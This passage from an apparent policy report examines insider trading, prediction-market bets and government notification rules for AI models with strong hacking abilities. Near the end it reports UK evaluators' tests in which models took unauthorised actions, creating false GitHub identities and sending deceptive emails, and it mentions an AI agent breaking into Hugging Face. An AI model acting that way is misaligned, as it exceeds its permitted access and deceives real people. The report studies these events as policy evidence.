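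The engineer might also use the model to find a serious flaw in another listed company's software and bet against that company. This is less uncertain than shadow trading because the information is about the company whose shares the engineer trades. But the information probably belongs to CrowdStrike, since the engineer found the flaw at work. An employee of an ordinary security firm could do the same, though a model that finds thousands of flaws offers many more opportunities.

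### An outside evaluator

An evaluator that Anthropic invites to test a model normally signs a contract and so has duties much like the investor's. If the AI company is listed, the evaluator may also owe a duty to the company's shareholders. In Dirks, the Supreme Court said that outsiders such as lawyers and consultants can become temporary insiders when a company gives them confidential information for its own purposes and expects them to keep it secret.

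A case from medicine shows the risk of relying on these duties. Sidney Gilman, a neurologist at the University of Michigan, chaired the committee that monitored safety in a trial of an Alzheimer's drug developed by Elan and Wyeth. He also earned about $1,000 an hour consulting for investors, including Mathew Martoma, a portfolio manager at the hedge fund SAC Capital. In July 2008 Gilman told Martoma about the disappointing results before presenting them at a conference. SAC sold its shares in both companies and bet against them, making profits and avoiding losses of about $275 million in total. A jury convicted Martoma in 2014, and a judge sentenced him to nine years in prison. Gilman avoided prosecution by cooperating.

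Gilman was a respected scientist whose contract required confidentiality, and the information was clearly material. AI evaluation has a similar weakness, because few people can judge whether a model is good at hacking, and hedge funds will pay to talk to them. An evaluator could reduce the risk by barring its staff from paid conversations with investors and from trading AI and cybersecurity shares.

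The rules are much looser for someone who tests a product without the maker's confidential information. In 2016 the security firm MedSec found flaws in heart devices made by St. Jude Medical. It took its findings to Muddy Waters, an investment firm, which bet against St. Jude's shares and then published the findings. An investor learned of a danger to patients before the patients, the manufacturer or the Food and Drug Administration did. The FDA confirmed in January 2017 that attackers could exploit flaws in a home transmitter that communicated with the implants. MedSec had done its own research and owed St. Jude no duty of confidence, so the trade was hard to challenge under insider-trading law. The same would probably be true of a fund that bought access to a public AI model and discovered a way around its safeguards.

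### A government official

The STOCK Act of 2012 makes an official's duty clearer than an investor's. Under the Act, members of Congress, their staff and federal employees owe the government and American citizens a duty of trust regarding material nonpublic information they obtain through their jobs. A tester at CAISI who shorted CrowdStrike after examining Mythos would breach this duty even if the tester had promised Anthropic nothing. The duty also covers information about any company, so the SEC would not need to check whether an employer's trading policy mentions competitors.

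Insider trading rules can be hard to enforce against legislators. Senator Richard Burr, who chaired the Senate Intelligence Committee, sold shares worth between about $630,000 and $1.7 million in February 2020, shortly before the market fell because of the pandemic. He had access to government briefings about the virus but said he had relied on public news. The Justice Department and the SEC investigated him and closed their cases without charges. A legislator who hears about an AI model's hacking ability in a closed briefing could offer the same defence, especially if newspapers have already published rumours.

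An official may also tip off someone else. David Blaszczak was a consultant who had worked at the agency that runs Medicare, the public health insurance scheme for older Americans. He learned from the agency about planned cuts in payments for some treatments before they were announced, and told a hedge fund, which bet against companies that the cuts would hurt. In 2018 a jury acquitted him and his co-defendants of securities fraud under Rule 10b-5, for which prosecutors had to prove that the official tipped for a personal benefit. The jury convicted them of other frauds that required them to have taken property but did not require proof of a personal benefit.

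The New York appeals court at first upheld those convictions. The Supreme Court told it to reconsider after ruling in a separate case that a government's regulatory decisions are not property. In December 2022, the appeals court ruled two to one in *United States v. Blaszczak* that the agency's confidential plans were not property either, because the agency was acting as a regulator and was not selling anything.

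Insider trading law protects two kinds of information about AI unequally. The Supreme Court held in *Carpenter v. United States* (1987) that a business's confidential information is its property. A company's hacking test results would probably qualify, even when the copy is in a government office. The Commerce Department's plan to restrict Fable 5 in June 2026 probably would not count as property, at least in New York, where prosecutors bring many of these cases. Yet the plan could have moved the market more than the test results. An official who personally traded on it would still breach the STOCK Act duty. A hedge fund that heard about it from an official who expected nothing in return might escape both a charge based on property and one based on the official's duty.

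Rules on who may trade have little effect if nobody notices the trades. Cheng Yi Liang, a chemist at the Food and Drug Administration, used an internal database to follow the agency's reviews of new drugs and traded before the decisions became public. He used accounts in other people's names and made about $3.7 million over roughly four years. Investigators installed software on his work computer that recorded his screen. Liang pleaded guilty in 2011 and received a five-year sentence. Telling a regulator early can therefore still put the information in the hands of someone who will trade on it. A testing centre can limit who sees each model's results, record who opens them and check staff members' trades.

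### A stranger with a leaked draft

A stranger who found the draft post about Mythos before Fortune reported on it, and then shorted CrowdStrike, would have owed no duty to Anthropic or to CrowdStrike's shareholders. Under Chiarella, the trade would therefore probably not have been illegal insider trading.

An older case supports this view. Barry Switzer, the University of Oklahoma football coach, overheard an executive at a track meet talking about the possible sale of a company. He and his friends bought its shares and made a large profit. A judge ruled in 1984 that Switzer had broken no securities law, because the executive had not meant to tip him off and gained nothing from it.

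The stranger's legal position would change if getting the file had required deception. In 2007 Oleksandr Dorozhko allegedly hacked into a server that held an unpublished earnings report. He spent about $42,000 on options that would pay off if the company's shares fell, and made about $286,000 the next morning. The federal appeals court in New York held in *SEC v. Dorozhko* (2009) that a hacker who lies to gain access, such as by posing as an authorised user, can commit securities fraud without owing anyone a duty. The court was less sure about a hacker who only exploits a weakness in the software. A visitor to Anthropic's open file store had no need to lie. Not all other courts have accepted the Dorozhko ruling, and computer misuse laws might apply even where securities law does not.

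The stranger would have faced more legal risk in the EU, where the Market Abuse Regulation bans trading by anyone who has inside information and knows, or ought to know, that it is inside information. This is close to the equal-access rule in Texas Gulf Sulphur, and it applies even though the stranger had made no promise. The stranger could still argue that a file on the open internet was already public.

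### Trading before announcements of cyberattacks

Joshua Mitts and Eric Talley (2019), in *Informed Trading and Cybersecurity Breaches*, looked for signs that people trade on early knowledge of security problems. They examined the market for put options, which pay off when a share price falls, before listed companies announced that hackers had broken in. They compared each breached company with similar companies that had announced no breach, to remove changes that affect the whole market, such as a general fear of falling prices. For example, if the number of outstanding puts rises from 1,000 to 1,300 on the breached companies before the announcement, and from 1,000 to 1,100 on the similar companies, the unexplained increase is 300 − 100 = 200 contracts.

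Mitts and Talley found significantly more trading in puts, and more puts outstanding, on the breached companies than on comparison companies before the announcements. The result held when they chose the comparison companies in several ways. It suggests that some traders knew about the breaches in advance, but the data do not identify them. They could have been employees, the hackers themselves, or outsiders who had noticed stolen records for sale, and some may have broken no insider-trading law.

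The study also argues that trading on security flaws is worse than most informed trading. Someone who knows about a coming merger can trade on it without damaging either company, but someone who knows about a security flaw can bet against the company and then use the flaw, or sell it to criminals, to make the price fall. An AI model that finds flaws quickly would make this easier. A member of the Discord group that got into Mythos could in principle have shorted a hospital company before attacking it, though there is no evidence that anyone did.

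Such trades might also be harder to detect than the ones Mitts and Talley studied. A breach affects one company, but news of a hacking model can move share prices across a whole industry, so a careful trader could spread bets across a dozen companies and leave little sign in any of them.

### Bets on AI releases

People can also bet directly on what an AI company will do, using prediction markets such as Polymarket and Kalshi. They buy contracts that pay out if a stated event happens, such as the release of a model by a certain date. In December 2025, a few accounts bet that OpenAI would release a new model by the 13th, and GPT-5.2 came out on the 11th. The Information reported that four of the accounts made over $13,000 between them. This is only modest evidence of a leak, since The Verge had reported about a week earlier that the model was coming soon.

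The bets placed before OpenAI launched its web browser were more suspicious. Thirteen new accounts with no trading history bet $309,486 on the right outcome in the 40 hours before the launch, according to a Wired report quoted in Slashdot's *OpenAI Fires an Employee For Prediction Market Insider Trading*. The data firm Unusual Whales flagged 77 positions in 60 accounts around OpenAI events as suspected insider trades. Some newcomers will always guess correctly, so it would help to know how many new accounts made similarly large bets and lost. OpenAI did fire an employee in early 2026 for using its confidential information on prediction markets, but it did not reveal who the employee was or what the bets were about.

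*Kalshi cracks down on insider trading* (Hong, 2026) describes a broader study by Mitts and Moran Ofir, which found that prediction-market bets won nearly 70% of the time, "well in excess of chance", and estimated the traders' profits at $143 million. Since every winning contract has a loser on the other side, these figures must cover a selected group of traders, not the whole market.

The known bets on AI companies concern release dates and executives' jobs, and none is known to have depended on a dangerous capability. But a company may delay a model after finding that it can hack, and an employee who knew about the delay could bet against the release without telling anyone the reason for the delay.

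The Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) regulates these markets in the United States, and its anti-fraud rule copies much of Rule 10b-5. An OpenAI employee who secretly bets on a release date is misusing the employer's information, as O'Hagan did. But the rule covers only contracts that are swaps or other products the CFTC regulates. A contract on an event can be a swap if the event could have financial, economic or commercial consequences.

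A criminal case in Manhattan is testing that definition. Prosecutors accuse Gannon Van Dyke, a former special forces soldier, of making more than $400,000 by betting $34,000 on the fall of the Venezuelan president, Nicolás Maduro, while helping to plan the raid that captured him. His lawyers say this was gambling, but prosecutors consider the contracts "inherently economic" (Tupikova, 2026, *DOJ Says the Green Beret's Maduro Contracts Are Swaps*). *Manhattan judge considers whether ex-special forces soldier's prediction market bet* (Fisher, 2026) reported that in October 2026 the judge seemed unconvinced by the defence's argument and pointed to Venezuela's oil wealth. She said the core of the alleged crime was an official's use of confidential information and that the swap was "just part of it". The trial was due to open on 7 December with the question still undecided (Tupikova, 2026, *Van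 Dyke Polymarket Trial Set to Open Over Maduro Capture Bets*).

Contracts on AI releases should pass this test more easily than contracts on a president's fall, because a major release obviously affects revenue and share prices. In a case closer to the technology industry, prosecutors say Google engineer Michele Spagnuolo made more than $1 million on Polymarket by using internal data about what people were searching for, according to ABC News' *Google information security engineer charged with using inside information* (2026). His lawyers asked the court in September to dismiss the charges. Lawyers from Akin argue in Law360's *Prediction Market Case Will Test US Insider Trading Reach* that the case may also clarify how far American law applies to trading abroad.

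The exchanges' own rules can be stricter than the law. CoinGape's *Kalshi Fines MrBeast Associate Over Insider Trading Amid State Crackdown* describes a Kalshi rule that bars anyone with material nonpublic information from trading related contracts, whether or not they owe a duty to the source of the information. The stranger with the leaked draft could therefore break Kalshi's rules without breaking insider-trading law. Kalshi used the rule against a video editor who had bet on the contents of his employer's videos. It fined him $20,000, suspended him for two years and reported him to the CFTC, according to WBHM's *Kalshi reveals insider trading case against editor for MrBeast*.

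AI companies also need their own rules on employee trading. Intelligize's *Easy Prediction for 2026* points out that Anthropic's plan for managing employees' trades in its shares would not stop an employee from betting on the date of a model release. OpenAI's policy already covers prediction markets, which is why it could fire its employee.

Robin Hanson, an economist who helped develop the idea of prediction markets, wants insiders to trade because "the purpose of the market is to inform decisions". If an employee's bet moves the price, the public may learn that a model is coming or has been delayed before the company says so. But the price of a contract on a release date reveals little about what the model can do. A hospital's security staff could not tell from a falling price whether the company had found a dangerous hacking ability or had run short of computers. Insiders would also have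 a reason to keep the danger secret until they had placed their bets.

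## Telling governments before release

Pre-deployment notification means that a company tells a government about an AI model or its capabilities before releasing the model or putting it to use. Securities law lets a company tell officials about a dangerous capability before it tells anyone else, but doesn't require it to, so any such duty has to come from rules about AI.

The rules differ in what triggers the notice, when it is due, what the company must hand over, who receives it and what the recipient can then do. Timing has the most influence on who learns first. If a law requires notice 30 days before a model's public release, officials will hear before the public, but the company could brief its investors 60 days before the release without breaking the law. None of the main rules in force in December 2026 ties the deadline for telling officials to when investors hear.

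### The 2023 order and the first testing agreements

In October 2023 President Biden issued Executive Order 14110, which created the first American duty to report on frontier models. He relied on the Defense Production Act, a Korean War law that gives presidents some power over industry for national defence. *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) explains that companies had to report their training activities, who held the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) and the results of red-team tests, in which people try to make a model do something harmful. The duty applied at first to models trained with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations, or 10^23 if the data were mainly genetic sequences.

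Companies also had to report planned training, so the Commerce Department could have learned of a model before it existed. But potential investors may also learn of a model at that stage, as they did from Anthropic's pitch deck in 2023. Test results would have reached officials more slowly. In September 2024 the department proposed that companies report every quarter, so a company that discovered a hacking ability early in a quarter could have waited about three months to report it. The department had not finished that rule when President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025.

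The testing agreements lasted longer. In August 2024 Anthropic and OpenAI agreed to give the US AI Safety Institute, since renamed CAISI and then CAISSI, access to major new models "prior to and following their public release". The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that these agreements did not provide for public transparency about the tests or include every frontier company. "Prior to" could also mean two months or two days. A tester with access can find things that a company's report leaves out, but the centre had no power to delay a release over what it found.

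### The 30-day window in Executive Order 14409

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June 2026, eight weeks after Anthropic announced Mythos. Its rules for frontier models concern only hacking, so a model that could help a novice make a biological weapon would fall outside them if it were bad at hacking. The order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), has the director of the National Security Agency use a classified test to decide which models are "covered frontier models". The Federation of American Scientists notes that the director both sets the standard and decides which models meet it.

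Companies take part voluntarily. A company can ask the government whether a model under development is covered. It can then give officials access for "up to 30 days" before it plans to release the model to "other trusted partners", and help officials choose those partners. Thirty days is a maximum, so a company that gives access only two days ahead still complies with the order. A draft from May allowed up to 90 days, and some industry officials wanted 14, according to the lobbying firm BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026). The law and policy site Just Security reported that Trump withdrew that draft hours before he was due to sign it, because of concerns that it could slow American companies in their race with China.

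The 30 days count back from the release to partners, which usually comes weeks before the public release. Early customers were trying Mythos by 26 March. If they counted as trusted partners, the full 30-day window would have opened by 24 February, the day Anthropic's staff began using the model. If only Project Glasswing counted, the window would have opened on 8 March, three weeks before the first press report that Anthropic was warning officials. Amazon and Google, which got Mythos through Glasswing, would have received it after the government did.

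Investors could still have heard about Mythos first, because the order concerns access to a model and does not limit what a company tells its shareholders. Anthropic could have described the early signs from training to the investors in its February round before either window opened. The nonprofit Protect Democracy's *Complaint* (2026), filed in a lawsuit over the government's AI rules, describes the window as "exclusive access" before a developer gives the model to "any other entity". The order does not contain the word "exclusive" and mentions only other trusted partners.

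Officials have had much more power in practice than the order gives them. Under the order, officials who receive a model can test it and help choose who gets it next. The order expressly creates no licence or permit for releasing a model, and Just Security argued in another analysis that courts would quickly stop a permit system with no basis in statute. But ten days after Trump signed the order, the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic's two newest models offline. Two weeks later, OpenAI announced that it was limiting its launch of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, from the liberal think tank Center for American Progress, describes the scheme as voluntary "in name only".

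That description goes slightly too far, since a company can still legally refuse to join. The Congressional Research Service lists refusal by major developers as one way the scheme could miss a dangerous model. But a company that has just watched the government switch off a competitor's product may not feel free to refuse.

### The unpublished August framework

The order gave officials 60 days to work out the details. They finished on time but declined to publish the result. In Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026), a White House official said that just because details are unclassified "doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone". On 4 August the White House went through the framework with a group that included OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Nvidia. Attendees could not scan or photograph it, Axios later reported, so even the companies following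 it were mostly relying on memory.

Outsiders know about the framework from people who attended or heard about the meetings. According to Axios, it covers closed models, whose weights the developer does not release, if they have state-of-the-art capabilities and pose a national security risk, but it doesn't clearly define either condition. One source joked that the government was in effect telling companies they would know a new frontier model when they made one. Various officials carry out the review, rather than a single agency. During the review, the model stays in a high-security environment, with detailed logs of who uses it and limits on employees' access. In *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy*, Nolan (2026) takes these employees to be the company's own staff.

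Officials also encouraged companies to submit models as close to public release as possible. This makes the test more realistic, because an early version may lack the safeguards and abilities of the finished product. But officials then see the model late, after the company has had weeks to tell investors about it. The order allows earlier conversations about models under development, but it is unclear how often companies have them.

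Protect Democracy sued four government bodies for the framework on 1 September. It asked for the procedures, the participants and the legal basis, but not the classified test. On 30 October the government withheld all 30 records it had found, totalling 60 pages, according to Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026), a small site's account of the government's letter. The government withheld the seven-page framework partly under the exemption for national security secrets, although an official had earlier indicated that the framework was not classified. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reports that the government refused despite a September agreement with Protect Democracy.

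The government had a better argument for keeping some other records secret. Twenty-eight of them were messages telling AI companies which trusted partners could use a model before its release, and officials said they had taken the names from the companies' confidential customer lists. A list of organisations with an unreleased hacking model would also help anyone trying to steal it. But neither reason explains why the public can't read the general procedure. Americans for Responsible Innovation, a nonprofit quoted by Nolan, argued that "if only tech companies know what's in the rulebook, it doesn't work".

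The secrecy could also give some investors an advantage. Protect Democracy named investors among the people affected and noted that two leading AI companies were preparing to sell shares to the public. Someone who bought Anthropic shares in November could not read the rules that might delay its next product. The company had seen the rules and could have described them to earlier investors under a confidentiality agreement, though nobody has shown that it did.

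Foreign governments are in a similar position to the public. Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* reported that it was unclear whether any of them could be trusted partners. Conner (2026) asks in *The Many Open Questions* whether the framework prevents companies from sharing models with other governments at all. If it does, or if the 30 days apply to those governments, the UK AI Security Institute would have to wait for a model that its testers might understand better than their American colleagues do.

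### California, New York and the European Union

The states and the EU impose binding duties on companies, mostly to send information about a model, whereas the federal order offers the government the model itself.

| Rule | Trigger | Timing | What the company hands over | Recipient | What the recipient can do |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14409 (voluntary) | Strong hacking ability on a classified test | Up to 30 days before release to other trusted partners | Access to the model | Federal agencies, including the NSA | Test the model and help choose partners |
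| California's SB 53: internal use | An assessment of catastrophic risk from the company's own use of its models | Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule | A summary of the assessment | Cal OES | Pass it to other officials |
| California's SB 53: incidents | A "critical safety incident" | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger | A description of the incident | Cal OES; in urgent cases, an authority such as the police | Respond, and pass it to other officials |
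| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Similar to California's | 72 hours for incidents; every three months for internal use | Similar to California's | An office in the Department of Financial Services | Oversee developers; the attorney general can seek fines |
| EU AI Act | Training with more than 10^25 operations, or equivalent capabilities | Within two weeks of meeting the threshold or learning that the model will meet it | Evidence that the model meets the threshold | European Commission | Demand information, test the model and restrict its sale |
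| EU Code of Practice (voluntary) | Release on the EU market | By the release, or up to 15 business days later in some cases | A detailed report on risks and safeguards | The Commission's AI Office | Use the Commission's powers under the Act |

California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 operations. Only developers with annual revenue above $500 million must report on internal use. The law defines "catastrophic risk" as a risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or causing more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident of certain kinds, such as a cyberattack that a model carries out without meaningful human oversight. A company sends California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of its risk assessment, not the tests behind it, and the summary is exempt from public records requests. The law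 also requires reports to the public.

If Anthropic's three-month reporting period had started on 24 February 2026, when its staff began using Mythos, its summary would have been due on 24 May, almost seven weeks after Anthropic announced the model publicly. On a different schedule, Cal OES might have received the summary in March. If a company is equally likely to discover something on any day, officials who rely on quarterly reports wait about 45 days on average to learn of it, long enough for a company to complete a funding round.

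Companies must report incidents sooner, but discovering a capability doesn't count as an incident. California's definition of a critical safety incident includes the theft of a model's weights that leads to death or injury, and a model deceiving its developer in a way that makes a catastrophe materially more likely. A company whose tests show that its model can break into power stations has no incident to report. Even real attacks can fall outside these definitions. When OpenAI's agent broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, state laws did not cover the attack, according to Axios, and the new federal framework had no process for reporting such incidents publicly.

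In January, under the RAISE Act, New York's Department of Financial Services will become the second state agency to receive these reports. It already supervises banks and insurers, so it may understand the danger to them better than an emergency office does. Neither state can use the reports to stop a company from releasing a model.

The EU requires the earliest notice. A provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will cross the computing threshold. According to the Act's preamble, companies can know this before training ends because they allocate computing power in advance. The Commission can therefore hear of a model before anyone has tested its hacking ability. At that stage, though, it learns roughly how large the model is but little about how dangerous it will be. Investors funding the training have probably heard the same estimate of its size.

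European officials may learn about the hacking ability itself much later. Companies that signed the Code of Practice promise to send the AI Office a report on the model's risks by the time they put it on the market. They can take up to 15 business days longer if they act in good faith and provide an interim report. The full analysis might therefore reach the AI Office three weeks after the model's release and months after it reached investors. But the Commission has the strongest powers of any recipient in the table. Since August 2026, it has been able to enforce these duties by restricting a model's sale or fining the provider up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

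### Models that never leave the company

Suppose our $500 billion company lets only its own staff use its hacking model, for research. Because it plans no release to partners, the 30-day window in Executive Order 14409 never opens. The company may ask the government whether the model is covered, but it doesn't have to. Lawyers disagree about whether the EU's AI Act applies to such a model. California does require a quarterly summary if the company and model are large enough, and that summary may be the only notice any government receives.

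*Under the Radar*, from the America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to the Trump administration, calls this the "undisclosed-models loophole". It estimates that in early 2026 the leading companies' internal models were about two months ahead of the best public ones. Even a company that plans to sell a model needs weeks to train it to refuse harmful requests and to make it cheaper to run. OpenAI announced its o3 model in December 2024 but didn't release it until four months later. Safe Superintelligence, founded by OpenAI co-founder Ilya Sutskever, has never released a model, so the government learns nothing about its work from a system based on releases.

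The institute worries most about theft. If a foreign state steals a model that the American government has never seen, it gains better hacking tools than the people defending American networks have. The institute also points out that the June export controls applied to Mythos 5 and Fable 5 by name, so foreign employees could still have used a stronger successor. Some reports suggested that Anthropic finished training one late that month. Kaplan's chart supports the general point by showing that Anthropic had three unreleased models by early December.

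The August framework may make the problem worse. Companies have a reason not to submit a model for government review if they lose much of their own access to it during the review. Given the productivity gains that Anthropic reported from Mythos, a month without such a model could slow a company's research considerably. A company can avoid that delay by keeping the model in-house, but then officials don't learn about it.

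The institute proposes three remedies. The government could interpret the order's phrase "under development" as giving it access to a model as soon as that model matches or beats the company's best on the classified test. The president could make such access compulsory for top companies. Or companies could report regularly, perhaps monthly, on their strongest internal models, including test scores and how much computing power they use to run them.

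Either of the first two remedies would probably put officials ahead of most investors, because the company would have to act when it measured the ability rather than when it planned a launch. But officials could receive a stream of nearly identical models, because a company saves many versions during training and each may be slightly better than the last. Requiring a minimum improvement on the test would reduce the number. A compulsory scheme would also need a legal basis that the current order doesn't have, although the 2023 order shows that a president can at least try to require reports under the Defense Production Act.

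Monthly reports would be cheaper and would cut the average wait from 45 days to 15, but a company could still tell an investor on the 2nd and the government on the 30th. An added rule could fix this by requiring a company that tells any investor about a dangerous capability to tell a designated agency no later than the same day. The rule would work much like Regulation FD, except that the company would have to inform officials instead of the market.

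### Proposals for earlier notice

A 2024 proposal, coordinated disclosure of dual-use capabilities, adapts the way software researchers report flaws to those who can fix them. A "dual-use" capability can help both attackers and defenders. Anyone who discovers one, inside or outside the AI company, would report it to a coordinator in the American government. The coordinator would assess the report and pass it to the agencies and firms able to respond, such as cybersecurity agencies for hacking or health agencies for biological weapons. This would give them as much time as possible to prepare before the public learned of the capability.

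A coordinator would give a small company somewhere to report a flaw like the one in Fable 5's safeguards, which Amazon could raise directly with the White House. Officials would learn of discoveries made inside an AI company before investors did only if reporting were compulsory and quick. The proposal includes both voluntary and compulsory reporting.

Executive Order 14409 created a clearinghouse to collect software flaws and coordinate repairs, which the White House launched in July as GOLD EAGLE. It could receive a report about the 27-year-old flaw that Mythos found in OpenBSD, but the order doesn't require a company to tell it that a model can find thousands of such flaws. Protect Democracy believes that the clearinghouse depends on legal protections for sharing information that lapsed for about six weeks in 2025 and that Congress has since renewed for short periods.

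In *Responsible Reporting*, Kolt and colleagues propose a wider exchange in which developers would tell governments about current and upcoming training runs, planned uses, test results, near misses and dangerous capabilities. Developers would also share the information on risks and safeguards with independent experts and other developers, but would give commercially sensitive details about development only to governments. To prevent free-riding, developers would receive information only if they contributed some themselves.

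A scheme in which developers report dangerous capabilities to each other and to officials at the same time could inform some investors as early as the government. Google is a developer and a large investor in Anthropic, and Microsoft is a developer and an investor in OpenAI. If Anthropic reported a new hacking ability through the scheme, Google would learn of it when the government did. The scheme could address this by delaying the reports to developers for a few weeks, or by restricting them to safety staff who may not discuss them with the people managing investments.

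Three proposals in Congress would go further than requiring notice. Transformer, a publication about AI policy, compared them in *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026). All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. They would leave stronger state laws in place. None had become law by early December.

- The FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan bill co-sponsored by Representative Lori Trahan, would put a civilian body in charge of overseeing frontier models. Trahan argued that AI governance "belongs in a civilian agency, where it can be seen and questioned", as Nolan reported.
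- Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require the government's approval before a company released an advanced model.
- The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would put government evaluators inside AI companies, though most of its measures would take 18 months to start.

An approval requirement like Schiff's guarantees that officials know about a model before the public can use it. It does less to ensure that officials know before investors, who could hear about the model before the company applied. Investors would also have a new reason to ask, because the chance of approval would affect the value of their shares. The SAFE AI Act is more likely to put officials first, because a government evaluator who works in the same building as the staff and sees the same test results doesn't have to wait for the company to decide it has something to report.

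Anthropic has begun a private version of this. METR and the other outside evaluators working inside the company could learn of a hacking ability within hours of its discovery. But they are not officials, and unless their contracts allow them to warn a government, a few more outsiders will simply know before the government does. The public record does not show whether the contracts allow this, and Anthropic's redactions to METR's October assessment show that it can restrict at least what evaluators publish. A clause allowing evaluators to report an urgent danger to a named agency would make the arrangement much more useful.

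Government evaluators could become too friendly with a company whose staff they see every day. For this reason, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission normally moves the inspectors it stations at nuclear power plants to a different plant after seven years. AI evaluators might need to move more often, because companies would want to hire them.

### Leaks, political misuse and delay

The Congressional Research Service warns that federal systems holding sensitive details about models would become a target for attackers. Some officials might also leak what they learned or trade on it, though the STOCK Act forbids such trading. The risk is greater if a company hands over a model's weights, which a thief could use to hack, than if it hands over a test summary showing that the model can hack. Officials usually don't need the weights, because they can run many tests on a model that stays on the company's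 computers. Keeping a model secret within the company is also risky, because someone might steal it before the people who could prepare for an attack know it exists.

Political misuse is harder to prevent. The Center for American Progress describes two hypothetical cases. In one, officials secretly approve the Republican National Committee as a trusted partner before an election but leave out its Democratic counterpart. In the other, they hold back one company's model while a competitor in which the president's family has invested goes ahead. There is no evidence that either has happened. But the administration restricted Anthropic's models during a bitter dispute with the company, and Allen (2026), in *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*, cites that dispute as a reason not to trust the administration with unpublished rules.

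This is a stronger argument against secret power over releases than against advance notice. An agency that only receives information has less opportunity to favour anyone, though it could still misuse what it knows. The Center for American Progress itself accepts that a president may sometimes need to restrict a dangerous model, but it wants Congress to make the power temporary and to require disclosure and access to the courts. Some information could go to two recipients that don't answer to the same politician, such as a federal agency and a state office. A company in a dispute with one could then still show that it had warned the other.

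A month's wait can be expensive in an industry where a leading model may stay ahead for only a few weeks. If our $500 billion company expects its new model to earn $1 billion a month, a 30-day delay postpones about $1 billion in revenue, and the company could lose some of that for good if a competitor launches first. The delay also hurts people outside the company, because hospitals and water companies have to wait to use the model to repair their systems.

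Much of this delay is avoidable. The company needs several weeks to prepare a model for sale anyway, and officials could test it during those weeks. If they receive it on the day the company finds the hacking ability, a 30-day review could be over before the model is ready. Under the August framework, companies are asked to submit models that are nearly finished, so the review comes at the end, when it is most likely to delay the launch. Earlier notice would be better for officials and cheaper for the company, although officials might need to run a shorter second test on the final version.

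Large companies may like this system more than their smaller competitors do. Staff in a Washington office can attend briefings, remember what they heard and talk to officials again the next day. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) reports that open-source developers were largely left out of the preview. The framework doesn't cover open models, whose weights anyone can download, so their makers avoid a review. But according to Nolan, some of them fear that customers will prefer closed models that seem to have the government's approval. Publishing the procedure would remove part of this advantage with little downside. California addresses another part by requiring only companies with large revenues to report on internal use, though this could miss a small company that builds something dangerous.

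Even a well-designed duty to report achieves little if the recipient can't understand what it receives. Kolt and colleagues think a government recipient needs good information security, technical skill, the authority and resources to respond, and independence. Few agencies have all four. The NSA has the skill and security but also an interest in using hacking tools itself. CAISI is a civilian body with a small budget. Cal OES knows how to handle emergencies but had to take part of its description of Mythos from a security company. Kolt and colleagues suggest dividing the information among agencies, with hacking results going to cybersecurity agencies and biological results to biosecurity agencies.

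Skilled evaluators make mistakes too. In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute gave two models internet access during hacking tests and switched off important safeguards. Nolan reported that the models took 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations, 17 by Mythos 5 and two by GPT-5.6 Sol. They created false identities on GitHub and sent deceptive emails to people who maintain software there. The institute is now building tighter network controls and live monitoring. A government that wants to receive dangerous models before anyone else needs such controls in place before the first model arrives.

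## Public reporting and inconsistent accounts

No American law requires an AI company to tell the public about a dangerous capability when it finds one. State AI laws and securities law require certain documents at certain times, and most of these come out when a model is released or later. Companies also give the public a different account from the ones they give investors and regulators, and they can face lawsuits when the accounts conflict.

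### Transparency reports and system cards

California's SB 53 requires a frontier developer to publish a transparency report before or when it deploys a new or substantially modified frontier model. Every developer the law covers must give basic facts, such as the release date, supported languages and intended uses. Those with annual revenue above $500 million must also summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk, the results, and how much outside evaluators took part. Our $500 billion company would have to mention its model's hacking ability in this summary.

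The law defines "deploy" as making a model available to a third party, so internal use doesn't count. Nor does giving outsiders a model mainly so they can develop or evaluate it. Anthropic therefore owed the public no report on Mythos when its staff began using the model on 24 February 2026. It is less clear whether it owed one by 26 March, when early customers had the model, because they may have been mainly evaluating it. Members of Project Glasswing used Mythos to search their own systems, which looks more like deployment. Anthropic published the system card on the day it announced Glasswing, 42 days after internal use began.

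A system card can serve as the transparency report. Companies published these cards for years before any law required them, but not always on time. Google made Gemini 2.5 Pro available in March 2025 and published its model card about three weeks later, and OpenAI released GPT-4.1 in April without a system card. New York's RAISE Act will set the same deadline as California from January 2027, according to *New State AI Laws Create Dual Misrepresentation Risk* (2026), by Pao, Brien and Quinn, partners at the law firm Cooley.

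California lets developers redact their reports to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. They must describe what kind of material they removed and why, as far as they safely can, and keep the full version for five years. Our company could warn people that its model is good at hacking without explaining how to use it for that. But no official has to approve the report before the company publishes it, and the company doesn't have to publish a report on a model it never deploys. The three internal models on Kaplan's chart may never be deployed, in which case no report on them would be required.

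### What listed companies must file

A listed company must also file reports with the SEC, which anyone can read.

| Document | When the public gets it | What a reader could learn about a hacking ability |
|---|---|---|
| Safety framework (California) | Already published; changes follow within 30 days | How the company tests for it |
| Transparency report or system card | By the day of deployment | A summary of the results |
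| Cal OES report on safety incidents | Once a year from 2027 | Nothing, unless it led to an incident; company names left out |
| Annual report (Form 10-K) | 60 to 90 days after the year ends | Whatever is material to investors |
| Quarterly report (Form 10-Q) | 40 to 45 days after the quarter ends | Material changes to the risks in the annual report |
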